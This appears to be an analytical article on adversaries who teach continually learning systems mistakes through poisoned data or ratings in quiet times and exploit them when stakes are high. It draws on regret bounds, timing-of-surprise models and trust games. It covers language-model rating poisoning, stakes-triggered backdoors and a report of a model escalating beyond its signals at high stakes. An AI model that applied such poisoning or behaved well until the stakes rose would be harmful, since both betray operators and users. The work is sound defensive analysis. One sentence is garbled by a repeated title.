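# Teaching a Learning System in Quiet Times to Exploit It When the Stakes Are High

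## What the attack is and what it requires

Many systems keep learning after they go into use. A spam filter adjusts to new mail, a pricing program adjusts to new sales, and chatbot companies train their models further on users' ratings. An outsider who supplies some of those inputs can influence what the system learns. The outsider can teach it a mistake during routine business and profit from that mistake later, when a decision is worth a great deal.

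A monitor that watches an internet provider's traffic for attacks may recalculate every week what normal traffic looks like. Someone who plans to flood one connection first sends bursts of junk data along the same route. The bursts are odd but harmless, so nobody blocks them, and they grow slightly each week. The monitor's range of normal traffic widens to include them, and it then classifies the real flood as normal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes tests of this attack on a detector for backbone networks. When the junk grew by 5 or 15 percent a week, the detector missed significantly more floods within a few weeks. Growth of 1 or 2 percent took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

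### The terms

A learning system is anything that changes its later behaviour in response to its inputs. The monitor is one, and so are an assistant with a memory, a language model in training, and a person. The adversary is an outsider who controls some of the inputs and gains from the system's mistakes. The stakes are how much someone can gain or lose on one decision. The adversary shapes what the system learns while the stakes are low (the teaching phase), then uses what it has learned when the stakes are high (the exploitation phase). For the monitor, the weeks of junk traffic are the teaching phase and the flood is the exploitation phase.

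Poisoning means influencing a system through the data it learns from. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also uses the word for direct tampering with a model's parameters or training process, which an outsider who only supplies inputs cannot do.

Some poisoning plants a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is met. That condition is the trigger. In NIST's example the trigger is a square of white pixels: after the poisoning, a picture with the square in it gets whatever label the adversary chose. Triggers can be much less crude. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also counts *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025)

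 concepts and other general features of a text as triggers. A model could then, in principle, learn to misbehave whenever a large sum of money is at issue, and the high stakes would themselves be the trigger. The traffic monitor has no backdoor. Its blindness along the chosen route is there all the time, and the adversary only has to pick the day.

Evasion is a different attack, in which the adversary deceives a trained system with a crafted input but doesn't change the system. For example, a spammer may get an advertisement into the inbox by disguising its telltale words, but the filter stays the same. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) called attacks that alter training "causative" and those that leave it alone "exploratory". They also explained that continual learning makes causative attacks easier because the system's decision rule changes constantly,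 which gives an adversary a chance to steer the change, and gradual steering may be hard to detect. In such a system, an email that evades the filter can later become a training example, and it counts as poisoning if it changes later decisions.

### Five conditions

The attack needs five things to hold at once:

1. The adversary can reach the data from which the system learns.
2. Teaching is cheap compared with the eventual prize.
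3. The lesson lasts until the adversary needs it.
4. Routine tests, on inputs like those the system usually meets, do not show it.
5. The adversary can act when the stakes are high, or can be present through a trigger.

For each piece of evidence that follows, from proofs to incidents, readers can check which of these five requirements it establishes, because a result that establishes only two or three is easy to mistake for a demonstration of the whole attack.

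*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how a user with no special access can teach a language model through ratings alone. The user writes a prompt to which the model gives varying answers, and rewards the wanted answer when it appears. Once the developer trains on those ratings, the behaviour also appears in ordinary conversations that lack the special prompt. Hundreds of examples were enough for a measurable effect, which persisted when honest users' feedback was mixed in. This is good evidence about the access and effort the attack requires, but weaker evidence that the behaviour lasts, because it is easier for an effect to survive some honest feedback than months of further training.

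Apostol Vassilev, in a presentation for NIST, puts the share of data needed to induce failures at about 0.001 percent, or one item in 100,000. Even that small share would be 10,000 documents in a training set of a billion. The difficulty of teaching the system also depends on how far planted data can move a given filter, and mathematicians have proved bounds on that movement.

NIST notes that a backdoor's trigger must be rare in normal operation, since a common one would degrade everyday performance and make users suspicious. But a rare trigger is unlikely to appear by chance at the right moment, so someone usually has to insert it. Backdoor attacks are therefore the only attacks in NIST's taxonomy of predictive systems that require control over both the training data and the later inputs.

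Some other kinds of poisoning don't require the adversary to trigger the mistake. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on a spam filter in which the adversary sends junk mail full of words that a particular legitimate email is likely to contain, so the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. They suggest that an unscrupulous business owner could use such poisoning to keep a competitor from receiving orders. In that case, the customers' own emails would trigger the mistake.

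### Why the timing of mistakes matters

A serious argument that continual learning makes a system safer starts from regret, which is how much worse a learner did over a whole run of decisions than the best single fixed action in hindsight. (A stricter measure, swap regret, matters in repeated games.) For many algorithms, regret provably grows no faster than the square root of the number of decisions, even if an adversary picks the losses within a known limit, so the average excess loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

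Paul Christiano (2016) pointed out in *Handling adversarial errors* that such guarantees can limit how many mistakes a learner makes in total, but that it is hard to say much about when the mistakes occur. If some feature of the world does not come up for a long time, the learner may stay ignorant of it until it does, and the ignorance does no damage before then.

In 2021 Christiano marked off a setting in which the timing matters little. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate it: the stakes are low if a small number of decisions can cause only a small amount of damage. A system that keeps retraining can then afford its mistakes. It may do badly for a while when the world changes, but new data arrives and the next version does better. With a perfect training objective, its total shortfall against a system that does what its developers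 intend stays within

O(ρk√T)

where ρ is the most that any one decision can cost, k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, and T is the number of decisions. The O means "up to a constant factor". For neural networks the argument is only heuristic, because the proof needs convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) losses and theirs are not.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions worth 1 each and retrains after every one. Leaving the constant aside, the bound is 1 × 1 × 100 = 100, or one percent of the total value. With a delay of 50 decisions, it rises to 5,000, or half the total value. If a single decision is instead worth 100,000, the bound becomes 10 million even with immediate retraining. That is about ninety times the value of all the decisions together, so the bound still holds but no longer offers any protection.

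The most important assumption here is that a few decisions never matter much, and an adversary can break it by waiting for one that matters a lot. An adversary who poisons the ratings also corrupts the training objective.

Ten mistakes in those 10,000 decisions cause a total loss of 10 if they all fall on decisions worth 1. If one of them falls on the decision worth 100,000, the loss is 100,009. The error rate is 0.1% in both cases. If the ten mistakes fell at random, one of them would hit the large decision about once in a thousand runs, and the expected loss would be about 110. Nearly all of the adversary's gain comes from choosing the moment. A system can therefore have a low average loss per decision and still suffer a ruinous loss once each mistake is weighted by its stakes.

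A guarantee that a learner will make at most ten mistakes can also allow far more than ten bad decisions, because only the bad decisions that are corrected count as mistakes. Christiano calculates that if the learner gets feedback on a random 1 percent of its decisions, it makes on average a hundred bad decisions for each one that is corrected, so a limit of ten mistakes allows about a thousand bad decisions.

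His other example is more extreme. A system answers whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. The checker asks the same question about each half of the range, tests whether the answers are consistent, picks one half at random and repeats the procedure until a single number remains, which a person checks by hand. Suppose the system has one false belief, that 1 is prime. Its main answer is then wrong every time, but its answers are all consistent, and the check reaches the fault only about once in 8,000 attempts. Nobody planted that belief, but it is the kind of fault an adversary would want, because routine tests would almost always miss it.

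A cleverer algorithm does not get rid of the problem. Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Scale-Free Online Learning*, observe that if an algorithm commits in advance to a limit on the size of losses, an adversary who exceeds the limit can make its regret arbitrarily large. They also prove a floor that applies to every algorithm with a bounded range of choices. For any list of loss sizes, some sequence of losses with those sizes forces regret of at least

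(D/√8) × √(sum of the squared sizes)

where D is the distance between the learner's two most different choices. For 10,000 losses of size 1 the floor is about 35 times D. If one of them has size 100,000 instead, it is about 35,355 times D. The adversary does not even have to teach the learner anything for this, since one large loss that the learner cannot predict is enough.

Cutkosky and Boahen (2017), in *Online Convex Optimization with Unconstrained Domains and Losses*, give a proof in which the adversary encourages behavior that it may later punish. In each round, the learner picks a number of any size without knowing how large the losses can get. The adversary gives a small, steady reward for larger numbers. If the learner raises its number slowly, it ends with high regret, because a large fixed number would have earned far more. If it raises its number quickly, it crosses a threshold,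 and the adversary then penalizes large numbers at a rate 2T times the earlier reward, where T is the number of rounds. Either way, the learner incurs a penalty that grows exponentially in nearly the square root of T. The theorem depends on unlimited choices and on the absence of a known ceiling for losses. The exponential penalty requires a loss far out of proportion to those before it, and it reduces to a constant if losses have a fixed ceiling or grow gradually enough.

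Regret is also limited as a guarantee of safety because its comparison with the best fixed action assumes that the adversary would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. An adversary who is teaching the learner reacts to what it does, so the assumption fails. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) concludes that ordinary regret then loses much of its meaning, and proposes policy regret, which also counts how the adversary would have reacted to the fixed action. No algorithm that observes only the results of its own actions can guarantee that policy regret will grow more slowly than the number of decisions against every adaptive adversary. Such guarantees are possible if the adversary has a bounded memory, which *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines as reacting only to a fixed number of the learner's most recent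 policies. These guarantees help least against an adversary who spends months on a lesson before using it, because that adversary has a long memory.

Buhl and colleagues' plan for trusting an AI research agent relies on retraining it during use, which they acknowledge breaks down where even a few errors can cause large harm. They therefore try to keep the stakes low by design. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and its operators then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues also assume that every remaining error has the worst possible result and ask whether the setting could withstand it, so their assessment doesn't depend on luck or timing. However, operators of a filter or payment system that serves the public can seldom limit the stakes in this way.

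Christiano and Buhl et al. both discuss a related worry, that a model itself may behave well until the stakes rise. In the attack described here, the strategy comes from an outsider, who must decide how long to wait, rather than from the model.

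## Models of when an adversary should wait and when it should strike

The choice between striking now and waiting came up in espionage long before it came up in machine learning. A double agent sends the enemy mostly true reports to win its trust, and a lie big enough to decide a battle will probably expose him. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Axelrod (1979) pointed out that using a cracked code, a spy or a new weapon risks revealing it, so its owner must decide whether the current event justifies that risk or whether to wait for a more important one.

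Axelrod used a die to illustrate the choice between waiting and striking. A player who strikes on every roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a 3 or higher raises the average to $8.25, the best possible result, while waiting for a 6 gives the worst, an average loss of $3. These figures fit a game in which each strike pays the number rolled and has an even chance of ending the game, while each pass costs half the number rolled.

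### Persistence and stealth

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapted the model to secret weaknesses in computer systems. In each period, say a year, the attacker sees the current stakes and knows how likely each level of stakes is in future, but not when it will come. The weakness's persistence P is the chance that it survives to the next period if unused, and its stealth S is the chance that it survives if used. A gain one period from now is worth w times the same gain today, where w is typically about 0.9.

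The attacker strikes whenever the stakes reach some threshold T. (Here T has nothing to do with the number of decisions.) Let p be the chance that the stakes reach T, G the average gain when they do, and V the value of holding the weakness. Then

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The first part covers periods in which the attacker strikes, gains G and keeps the weakness with probability S. The second covers periods in which the attacker waits. Collecting the V terms gives

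V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

Suppose a fair die sets the stakes, w is 0.9, and using the weakness halves the chance that it survives, so that S = P/2. With P = 0.8 and a threshold of 3, the attacker strikes in two periods out of three and gains an average of 4.5 per strike. The numerator is then 3, the denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, and the weakness is worth 5.77.

| Strike on | Value if P = 0.8 | Value if P = 1.0 |
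|---|---|---|
| any roll | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 2 or more | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 3 or more | **5.77** | 7.50 |
| 4 or more | 5.43 | **7.69** |
| 5 or more | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 6 only | 2.94 | 5.71 |

An attacker has good reason to wait for a roll of 4 if the weakness never disappears by itself. If P is only 0.1, the attacker should strike on any roll, because the weakness will probably be gone by next year.

A quicker way to find the threshold is to compare the values of striking and waiting. Striking at stakes s is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the attacker should strike when s is at least w(P − S)V. For P = 0.8 this threshold is about 2.1, so the attacker waits at stakes of 2 and strikes at stakes of 3. P − S is the extra risk that comes from using the weakness, and if it is zero, the attacker has no reason to wait.

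High stealth therefore makes an attacker less patient. With P held at 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.7, because the attacker can repeat an attack that nobody notices. Skewed stakes make the attacker more patient. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold rises from the third face to the fourth when P = 0.8, and from the fourth to the fifth when P = 1.0. The stakes hardly vary for criminals with stolen credit-card details, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that such people should strike as soon and for as long as they can. Waiting is worthwhile when stealth is low, persistence is high and rare events carry very large stakes.

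Axelrod and Iliev compare the model with four episodes. One is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It relied on four undisclosed software flaws, so its persistence was probably low, but it was stealthy enough to go undetected for 17 months. Because the stakes were high, the best choice under the model was to use it early, as apparently happened. In contrast, Axelrod and Iliev judge that China struck too early when it halted rare-earth exports in 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. China controlled 97 percent of world exports and could probably have kept that power for years, but the halt prompted Japan, the United States and others to invest in other sources. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence and stealth after the events and treated the one case that did not fit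 as the attacker's mistake.

### Applying the model to a taught mistake

Axelrod and Iliev wrote about software flaws, but their equation also applies to a mistake that an adversary has taught a learning system. Suppose the stakes are 1,000 in a random one percent of periods and 1 in the rest, the discount factor w is 0.99, and stealth S is half of persistence P. If the taught mistake has a persistence of 0.99, waiting for a period when the stakes are 1,000 is worth about 403, while striking in every period is worth about 22.

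Now suppose the owner retrains the system so thoroughly that persistence drops to 0.5. The chance that the mistake lasts until the first large decision falls from about 50 percent to 2 percent. The adversary should still wait, because waiting is worth about 20 and striking every time is worth only about 15. Striking at once becomes better only when persistence falls below roughly 0.17. Retraining can therefore remove most of the danger without visibly changing the adversary's behaviour.

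A period without attacks is weak evidence of safety. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate. Axelrod had earlier suggested that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large.

A software flaw lasts until someone patches it, and rediscovery is rare. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that other people independently found only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws in two popular browsers within three years. A taught mistake, by contrast, may fade as new data arrives, although the adversary can teach it again. An owner who retrains on an archive that still contains the planted data will also reteach the mistake, with no further effort from the adversary. Retraining lowers persistence only if the new data contradicts or replaces the planted data.

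The risk of waiting also depends on how much time passes between events. Axelrod noted that if the risk to a secret resource is constant per year, the risk per event is greater in peacetime, when events are few, which gives its owner a reason to use it on smaller things. Similarly, if important decisions come once a year, a mistake with a 98 percent chance of surviving each weekly retraining has only about a 35 percent chance of lasting from one decision to the next.

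### When the lesson is trust

An adversary can also teach its victim to trust a source. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone with uncertain motives. Only actions can communicate reliability, so even an enemy can benefit from acting like a friend, building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information and, in some situations, exploiting it later. *Dynamic Deception* (Anderson and Smith, 2013) summarises Sobel's equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. A sender who would profit from lying today sometimes tells the truth to have better opportunities to lie later.

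In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, this kind of trust has high persistence and very low stealth, since it survives while the enemy behaves well but may not survive one exposed lie. With P = 1, S = 0 and w = 0.9, the best policy in the die game is to wait for a 5 or a 6. But their equation leaves out any losses from waiting, and an enemy posing as a friend has to provide real help until it strikes. Axelrod's original game, in which passing cost money, is closer to this situation.

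*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a policy with two trust levels for cases where trust can recover. The sender reports honestly until trust reaches the upper level, then passes off low quality as high until trust falls below the lower level, and then returns to honesty. A trust level between the two therefore doesn't show whether the sender is currently being honest.

Language models have produced a similar pattern in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude matched its actions to its signals 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but often went further than it had signalled when they were high. It had usually followed through, so its opponents could not dismiss its signals. Claude's good record at low stakes was a poor predictor of its conduct at high stakes, but this doesn't establish that it kept its word early on in order to exploit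 that record later.

### Starting small

A natural defence is to start with small stakes and raise them only as the other side proves reliable. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models partners who are unsure of each other. They set the stakes jointly, and each chooses whether to cooperate or betray. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that in the most efficient arrangements, the stakes generally start small and grow, and good and bad partners separate quickly. Two good partners can then cooperate however pessimistic they were at first.

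Kreps (2018), in *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, an exploratory draft, works out how fast the stakes can grow before a bad partner prefers to wait. Alice chooses the scale of her dealings with Bob, from 0 to 1, and drops him for good if he betrays her. At full scale, an evil Bob loses 1 in each period in which he treats her well and gains B when he betrays her. Both amounts shrink in proportion to the scale. If he betrays her now, at scale ρ, he gets ρB. If he waits one period, he pays ρ now and later gets ρ′B at the new scale ρ′, discounted by δ. He therefore waits if

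ρ′/ρ > (B + 1)/(δB)

With δ = 0.9 and B = 3, evil Bob gains by waiting only if the scale grows by more than 48 percent a period. For B = 10 the figure is 22 percent, and for B = 100 it is 12 percent. The more Bob stands to gain, the more slowly Alice must increase the scale if she wants him to reveal himself early. A token task followed by a jump to full scale doesn't work, because evil Bob waits for the jump.

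Alice doesn't know which Bob she faces. In one of Kreps's examples, at full scale she earns 1 in each period that Bob treats her well and loses 7 if he betrays her. Bob is evil with probability one half, and an evil Bob has B = 3 with probability 0.7 and B = 25 otherwise. Her best plan is to start at about 30 percent of full scale and reach full scale in period 5. The impatient Bob betrays her immediately, and she loses about 2. The patient Bob treats her well for five periods and then betrays her at full scale.

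Alice accepts this because under a slower plan she would lose more in dealings with good Bobs than she would save. She also benefits from the patient Bob's good behaviour while he waits, and discounting shrinks the later loss. In Kreps's model, with a single evil type, she does better as B rises above her own loss. This result depends on Alice being able to choose and cap the scale, so it should not reassure the owner of a public system.

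Alice must also stick to her plan. Suppose the plan leads every evil Bob to betray her in the first period. If Bob doesn't betray her then, she will conclude that he is good and want to go straight to full scale. An evil Bob who foresees this will wait. Kreps suggests that an employer who deals with many Bobs might stick to the schedule to protect a reputation for doing so. Even then, Alice needs to recognise a betrayal when it happens, which is hard when someone poisons a system's ratings through many small betrayals that look like ordinary feedback.

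### Inspection and ordinary noise

A clean record also tends to reduce checking. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a sender who may deceive and a receiver who can pay to check. A check always reveals the truth, and a discovered deception ends the relationship. Each check that finds the sender honest makes the receiver more confident, and the receiver checks only while confidence is low enough, so checking tapers off. Discoveries of deception cluster when checking surges.

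In a simplified version, the lowest chance of inspection that deters deception is (1 − δ)/δ. This is 11 percent for δ = 0.9 but about 1 percent for δ = 0.99, because a more patient sender has more to lose. The formula assumes that every deception is worth the same. If one is worth M times the usual amount and the stakes then return to normal, the lowest chance becomes M(1 − δ)/δ. With δ = 0.9, this reaches 100 percent at M = 9, and for any larger M even certain inspection fails to deter. The threat of ending the relationship therefore works against routine cheating but is a poor defence against someone who plans to cheat once, when the stakes are high.

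*Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) finds that a target whose messages may be read by a spy relaxes in a similar way. Each time the spy does nothing, the target grows less suspicious and writes more honestly, so its messages become more useful and the spy is more tempted to act. While the target is still fairly suspicious, a spy who is reading the messages acts only some of the time, so a quiet period does not prove that nobody is reading them. Once suspicion falls below a level that depends on how much harm misleading messages do, the target becomes completely honest and a spy who is reading the messages strikes with certainty. If nothing happens even then, the target can conclude that nobody is reading them.

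A deceiver may also hide in ordinary noise. *Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) models a predator approaching its prey through a forest that makes random noises. A step adds a noise only if the predator takes it during silence. If the prey thinks danger unlikely, the predator can limit its steps to moments of natural noise and postpone the attack indefinitely. The forest then sounds exactly as it would without a predator, so no analysis of the noise can reveal one.

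If the prey is suspicious from the start, the predator can't reduce that suspicion by stepping only when other noise covers the sound. It must make a lot of noise, so that the prey comes to associate danger with constant noise and finds an occasional silence reassuring. Suppose the prey initially puts the chance of danger at 80 percent and relaxes when its estimate is 50 percent or less. The predator's quickest strategy is to step in 75 percent of natural silences at first, so that the first silence it leaves unbroken lowers the prey's estimate to 50 percent. This strategy leaves a trace, because the longer a run of noise lasts, the more likely it is to continue.

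Noor and Payró give the example of the luxury group LVMH, which bought shares in Hermès in lots of 4.9 percent because French law required disclosure above 5 percent. Staying below the threshold did not hide the purchases, and the takeover failed because Hermès noticed how little of its stock was trading.

The predator in this model has unlimited patience, which real adversaries lack. Anderson and Smith allow for impatience and find that an informed player exploits an advantage fully from the start when noise or impatience is large enough. This agrees with Axelrod and Iliev's model, in which greater stealth is a reason to strike sooner.

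### What the adversary knows and controls

Axelrod and Iliev assume that the attacker knows the current stakes. If the adversary can't tell large decisions from small ones, its best strategy is to strike every time. In the die game with P = 0.8, the value then falls only from 5.77 to 5.47, but in the example with rare stakes of 1,000, it falls from about 403 to 22. Concealing which decisions matter would therefore remove most of the gain from waiting in the cases where waiting is most dangerous. A backdoor triggered by high stakes would get around this concealment.

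An adversary who knows the stakes also needs the taught mistake to affect the decision. Axelrod observed that a secret about tank operations has low stakes in a battle fought mainly in the air, however important the battle is. An adversary who teaches a narrow mistake may have to wait for a high-stakes decision that the mistake would affect. Each extra condition lengthens the wait, and the mistake may disappear in the meantime.

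In both timing models, the stakes also don't depend on the adversary's own acts. This is a reasonable assumption when the stakes rise because a war breaks out, but a poor one when they rise because the target trusts the adversary more. Kreps's Alice raises the scale after good behaviour, and the target in Bils and colleagues' paper becomes more candid after each quiet period. If every quiet period raises the stakes by 10 percent, a discount factor of 0.9 acts like one of 0.99 for as long as the adversary waits. The fixed-stakes model therefore underestimates how patient such an adversary should be.

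The defender can also influence the stakes. Axelrod remarked that negotiators can sometimes divide a treaty into stages of roughly equal importance, as with staged troop withdrawals, so that betrayal is never worthwhile for either side. He also proved that a fixed threshold is the best policy in his model but not necessarily in a broader class of models, so a defender can't assume that small decisions are safe from attack.

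The model also treats P and S as fixed, although a real victim may grow more careful when it suspects an attack. The trust models include a wary victim who understands that an enemy would behave like a friend. Many learning algorithms make no allowance for an adversary. They apply a fixed update rule to whatever data arrives, so an adversary who knows the rule can calculate in advance how each piece of data will change the system.

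## Proofs that a learner can be led in repeated games

Many learning programs follow a simple update rule: they favour whatever has paid best so far. Multiplicative weights, a widely used algorithm, keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and plays each action with a probability proportional to

e^(η × total)

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, it plays an action that is 500 points behind the leader less than 1 percent as often as the leader.

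Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, call such learners mean-based. In a game of T rounds, a mean-based learner plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff so far is more than γT below another's. The value of γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Many standard low-regret algorithms fit this definition.

The usual benchmark for judging whether an adversary has led a learner astray is the Stackelberg value, the most the adversary can earn per round by openly committing to one strategy, possibly a random mixture, while the learner makes its best reply. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that under mild conditions an adversary can get arbitrarily close to this value against any low-regret learner by playing the same strategy in every round. They also proved that in some games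 an adversary can do much better by teaching the learner first and switching strategies later.

### A game with one switch

In their example the adversary chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell gives the adversary's payoff and then the learner's. (One payoff depends on γ, and 0.1 is a convenient value for it.)

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
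| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The adversary wants the learner to play Right against Bottom, but a learner who expects Bottom more than half the time will play Mid. If the adversary commits to an even mixture, the learner plays Right and the adversary averages 0. Committing to Top also gives 0, and no other commitment does better, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose the adversary plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000 against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total.

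| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | The learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | −5,000 | 0 | Left |
| 5,500 | 0 | −4,500 | 0 | moves from Left to Right |
| 7,500 | −2,000 | −2,500 | 0 | Right |
| 10,000 | −4,500 | 0 | 0 | Right until the end |

After the switch, Left loses a point every round, but it starts with a total of 500, so the learner keeps playing it for 500 rounds. The learner then moves to Right, although Mid is the best reply to Bottom, because Mid lost 5,000 points in the first half and needs the whole second half to recover them. The adversary then collects 2 points a round for about 4,500 rounds, about 9,000 in total. Multiplicative weights with η = 0.01 shifts between actions more gradually, but the adversary still gains about 7,300.

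The learner's ordinary regret is about zero, because it finishes with a total of 0 and would have done the same by always playing Mid or always playing Right. Its swap regret is about 4,500, because the adversary played Bottom whenever the learner played Right, and Mid would have earned the learner one more point each time.

Testing the learner at the halfway point would reveal no problem, because Left is the correct reply to Top. The weakness is Mid's 5,000-point deficit, which doesn't affect how the learner plays until the adversary changes its own play.

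### When some rounds count for more

Every round counts equally in Deng and colleagues' game. To go beyond their paper, suppose each round in the second half counts 100 times as much as one in the first. A learner that keeps adding up unweighted payoffs behaves exactly as before. It forgoes 100 points in each of its 4,500 rounds on Right, about 450,000 in all, and another 100,000 during the 500 rounds on Left. The adversary's gain rises to about 900,000.

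The obvious remedy is for the learner to multiply each payoff by the stakes before adding it to the total. The totals at halfway are the same, but Left then loses 100 points a round and Mid gains 100. The learner leaves Left for Right after 5 rounds and moves to Mid after about 50. It gives up only about 4,500 points while on Right, one percent of the earlier figure. The adversary gains about 9,000 and must then stop playing Bottom, because it would lose 200 points a round against a learner on Mid.

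This remedy creates a new weakness if the adversary can fake the stakes. Fifty rounds of Top that falsely appear to be worth 100 each would give the learner the same totals as 5,000 rounds truly worth 1 each. If the adversary can inflate all 5,000 rounds, Mid starts the second half 500,000 points behind, and the learner again loses the full 450,000. The learner therefore needs a measure of the stakes that the adversary can't influence. It also needs enough high-stakes rounds to learn from, because if there is only one, the correction comes too late.

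### A seller who gives things away

Braverman and colleagues had earlier found a similar attack in auctions, where a seller exploits a buyer who learns how to bid. They cite evidence that most advertisers bidding on the search engine Bing behave much like low-regret learners.

In their example, the seller offers one item per round. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. Over 12,000 rounds, the best fixed price would bring in 3,000. The seller instead lets the buyer bid either 0, which wins nothing, or 1, which wins the item at a price the buyer learns afterwards. That price is 0 for the first 6,000 rounds and 1 for the next 6,000.

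The buyer keeps a separate record for each value of the item. When the item is worth 1/4, the free rounds have made bidding look so good that the buyer keeps overpaying until round 8,000. When it is worth 1/2, the accumulated surplus lasts until the end. The seller earns 2,000 between rounds 6,000 and 8,000 and another 2,000 after that, or 4,000 in total. By adding more bidding options, the seller can take nearly all of the 6,000 that the items are worth to the buyer, and the same auction works for any distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this to several buyers at once. The seller needs to know only that the buyers are mean-based, not which algorithm they use.

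The buyer can't tell whether the high prices are the new norm or an anomaly. As Braverman and colleagues point out, we know that the buyer should stop overpaying only because we know the seller's plan.

A buyer who never bids more than the item is worth is harder to exploit, but in the same example the seller can still earn 3,500, more than 3,000, by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it. Braverman and colleagues also give a complete defence, in which the buyer compares its results at each value with what it would have earned by bidding as it does at lower values. In the example, the buyer who values the item at 1/2 would notice that it should have stopped bidding at round 8,000, as it did when the item was worth 1/4. In the long run, the seller can earn no more from such a buyer than it would with the best fixed price.

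### An expert who earns weight before lying

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that predicts yes-or-no outcomes by combining the advice of two experts and learning whose advice to follow. The honest expert is right with probability μ, while the malicious one knows the true outcome and wants the system to be wrong. Whenever an expert errs, the system multiplies that expert's weight by a constant ε below 1, so the malicious expert's share of the total weight changes only when the two disagree.

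If the malicious expert has to fix all its answers in advance, lying every time is close to the best it can do. Etesami and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is not very robust, since a naive attacker does almost as much harm as a sophisticated one. But their formula shows that this harm is small. With ε = 1/e (about 0.37), an expert who always lies loses its influence almost at once, so it adds less than one wrong prediction in total to the honest expert's own errors.

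An adaptive expert does lasting damage by mixing truth and lies, and can compute the best mixture efficiently. In the long run, the system's average loss per prediction is above 1 − μ but no higher than 1 − μ², where μ is the honest expert's accuracy. If μ is 0.9, the average loss is between 0.10 and 0.19.

These results treat all predictions as equally important. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an important prediction follows 100 ordinary ones, with μ = 0.9 and ε = 1/e. If the malicious expert tells the truth throughout the ordinary predictions, the honest expert will make about ten errors that the malicious one avoids. The malicious expert then holds more than 99.99 percent of the weight and can decide the important prediction alone. To gain this weight it has to help the system, which loses only about 1 point over the 100 predictions instead of 10. But the plan does more total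 damage than constant lying if the last prediction is worth more than about 11 ordinary ones.

### Which learners resist

Deng and colleagues identified three cases in which an adversary can't, in the long run, beat the Stackelberg value by more than a negligible amount per round. One is a constant-sum game, in which anything one side gains the other loses. Low regret there guarantees the learner about as much as the best fixed reply to the adversary's average play, which leaves no extra gain for the adversary. The other two cases are learners with only two actions and learners with no swap regret, whose average swap regret per round shrinks to zero.

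Low swap regret protects a learner because it limits what the adversary can earn across the rounds in which the learner played any given action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the adversary played some mixture of Top and Bottom. If Right was not the best reply to that mixture, the learner could have gained by swapping Right for something else, so it would have swap regret. If Right was the best reply, the adversary did no better in those rounds than if it had openly committed to the same mixture, which by definition earns at most the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to Left and Mid. In Deng and colleagues' game, a learner without swap regret would stay on Right only if the adversary played Top in at least about half of those rounds, and the adversary's profit would then disappear.

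With two actions, low regret implies low swap regret. The learner can replace every action with the first, replace every action with the second, or exchange the two, and the gain from the exchange is the sum of the other two gains.

All three protections rely on payoffs that reflect the real stakes. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors, which is constant-sum, the second half is again worth 100 times as much, and the learner ignores the difference. The adversary plays Rock for the 5,000 low-stakes rounds and loses a point each time to Paper. It then switches to Scissors. The learner keeps playing Paper for another 2,500 rounds, and the adversary wins 250,000 points. At that point the learner has neither regret nor swap regret by its own unweighted totals, and the adversary can play at random from then on. If the learner weighted its totals by stakes, it would abandon Paper after about 25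 rounds, and the adversary would lose more on the teaching than it won afterward.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that in ordinary two-player games, low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient to hold an adversary to the Stackelberg value. If a learner can suffer swap regret R, there is some game in which an adversary earns R/2 more than that value in total. Low swap regret is not enough when the learner has private information, such as a buyer's value for an item. An adversary can still exploit a learner that runs a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each value. The paper proposes a stronger condition that prevents this, but its algorithm for meeting the condition becomes impractical when there are many possible values.

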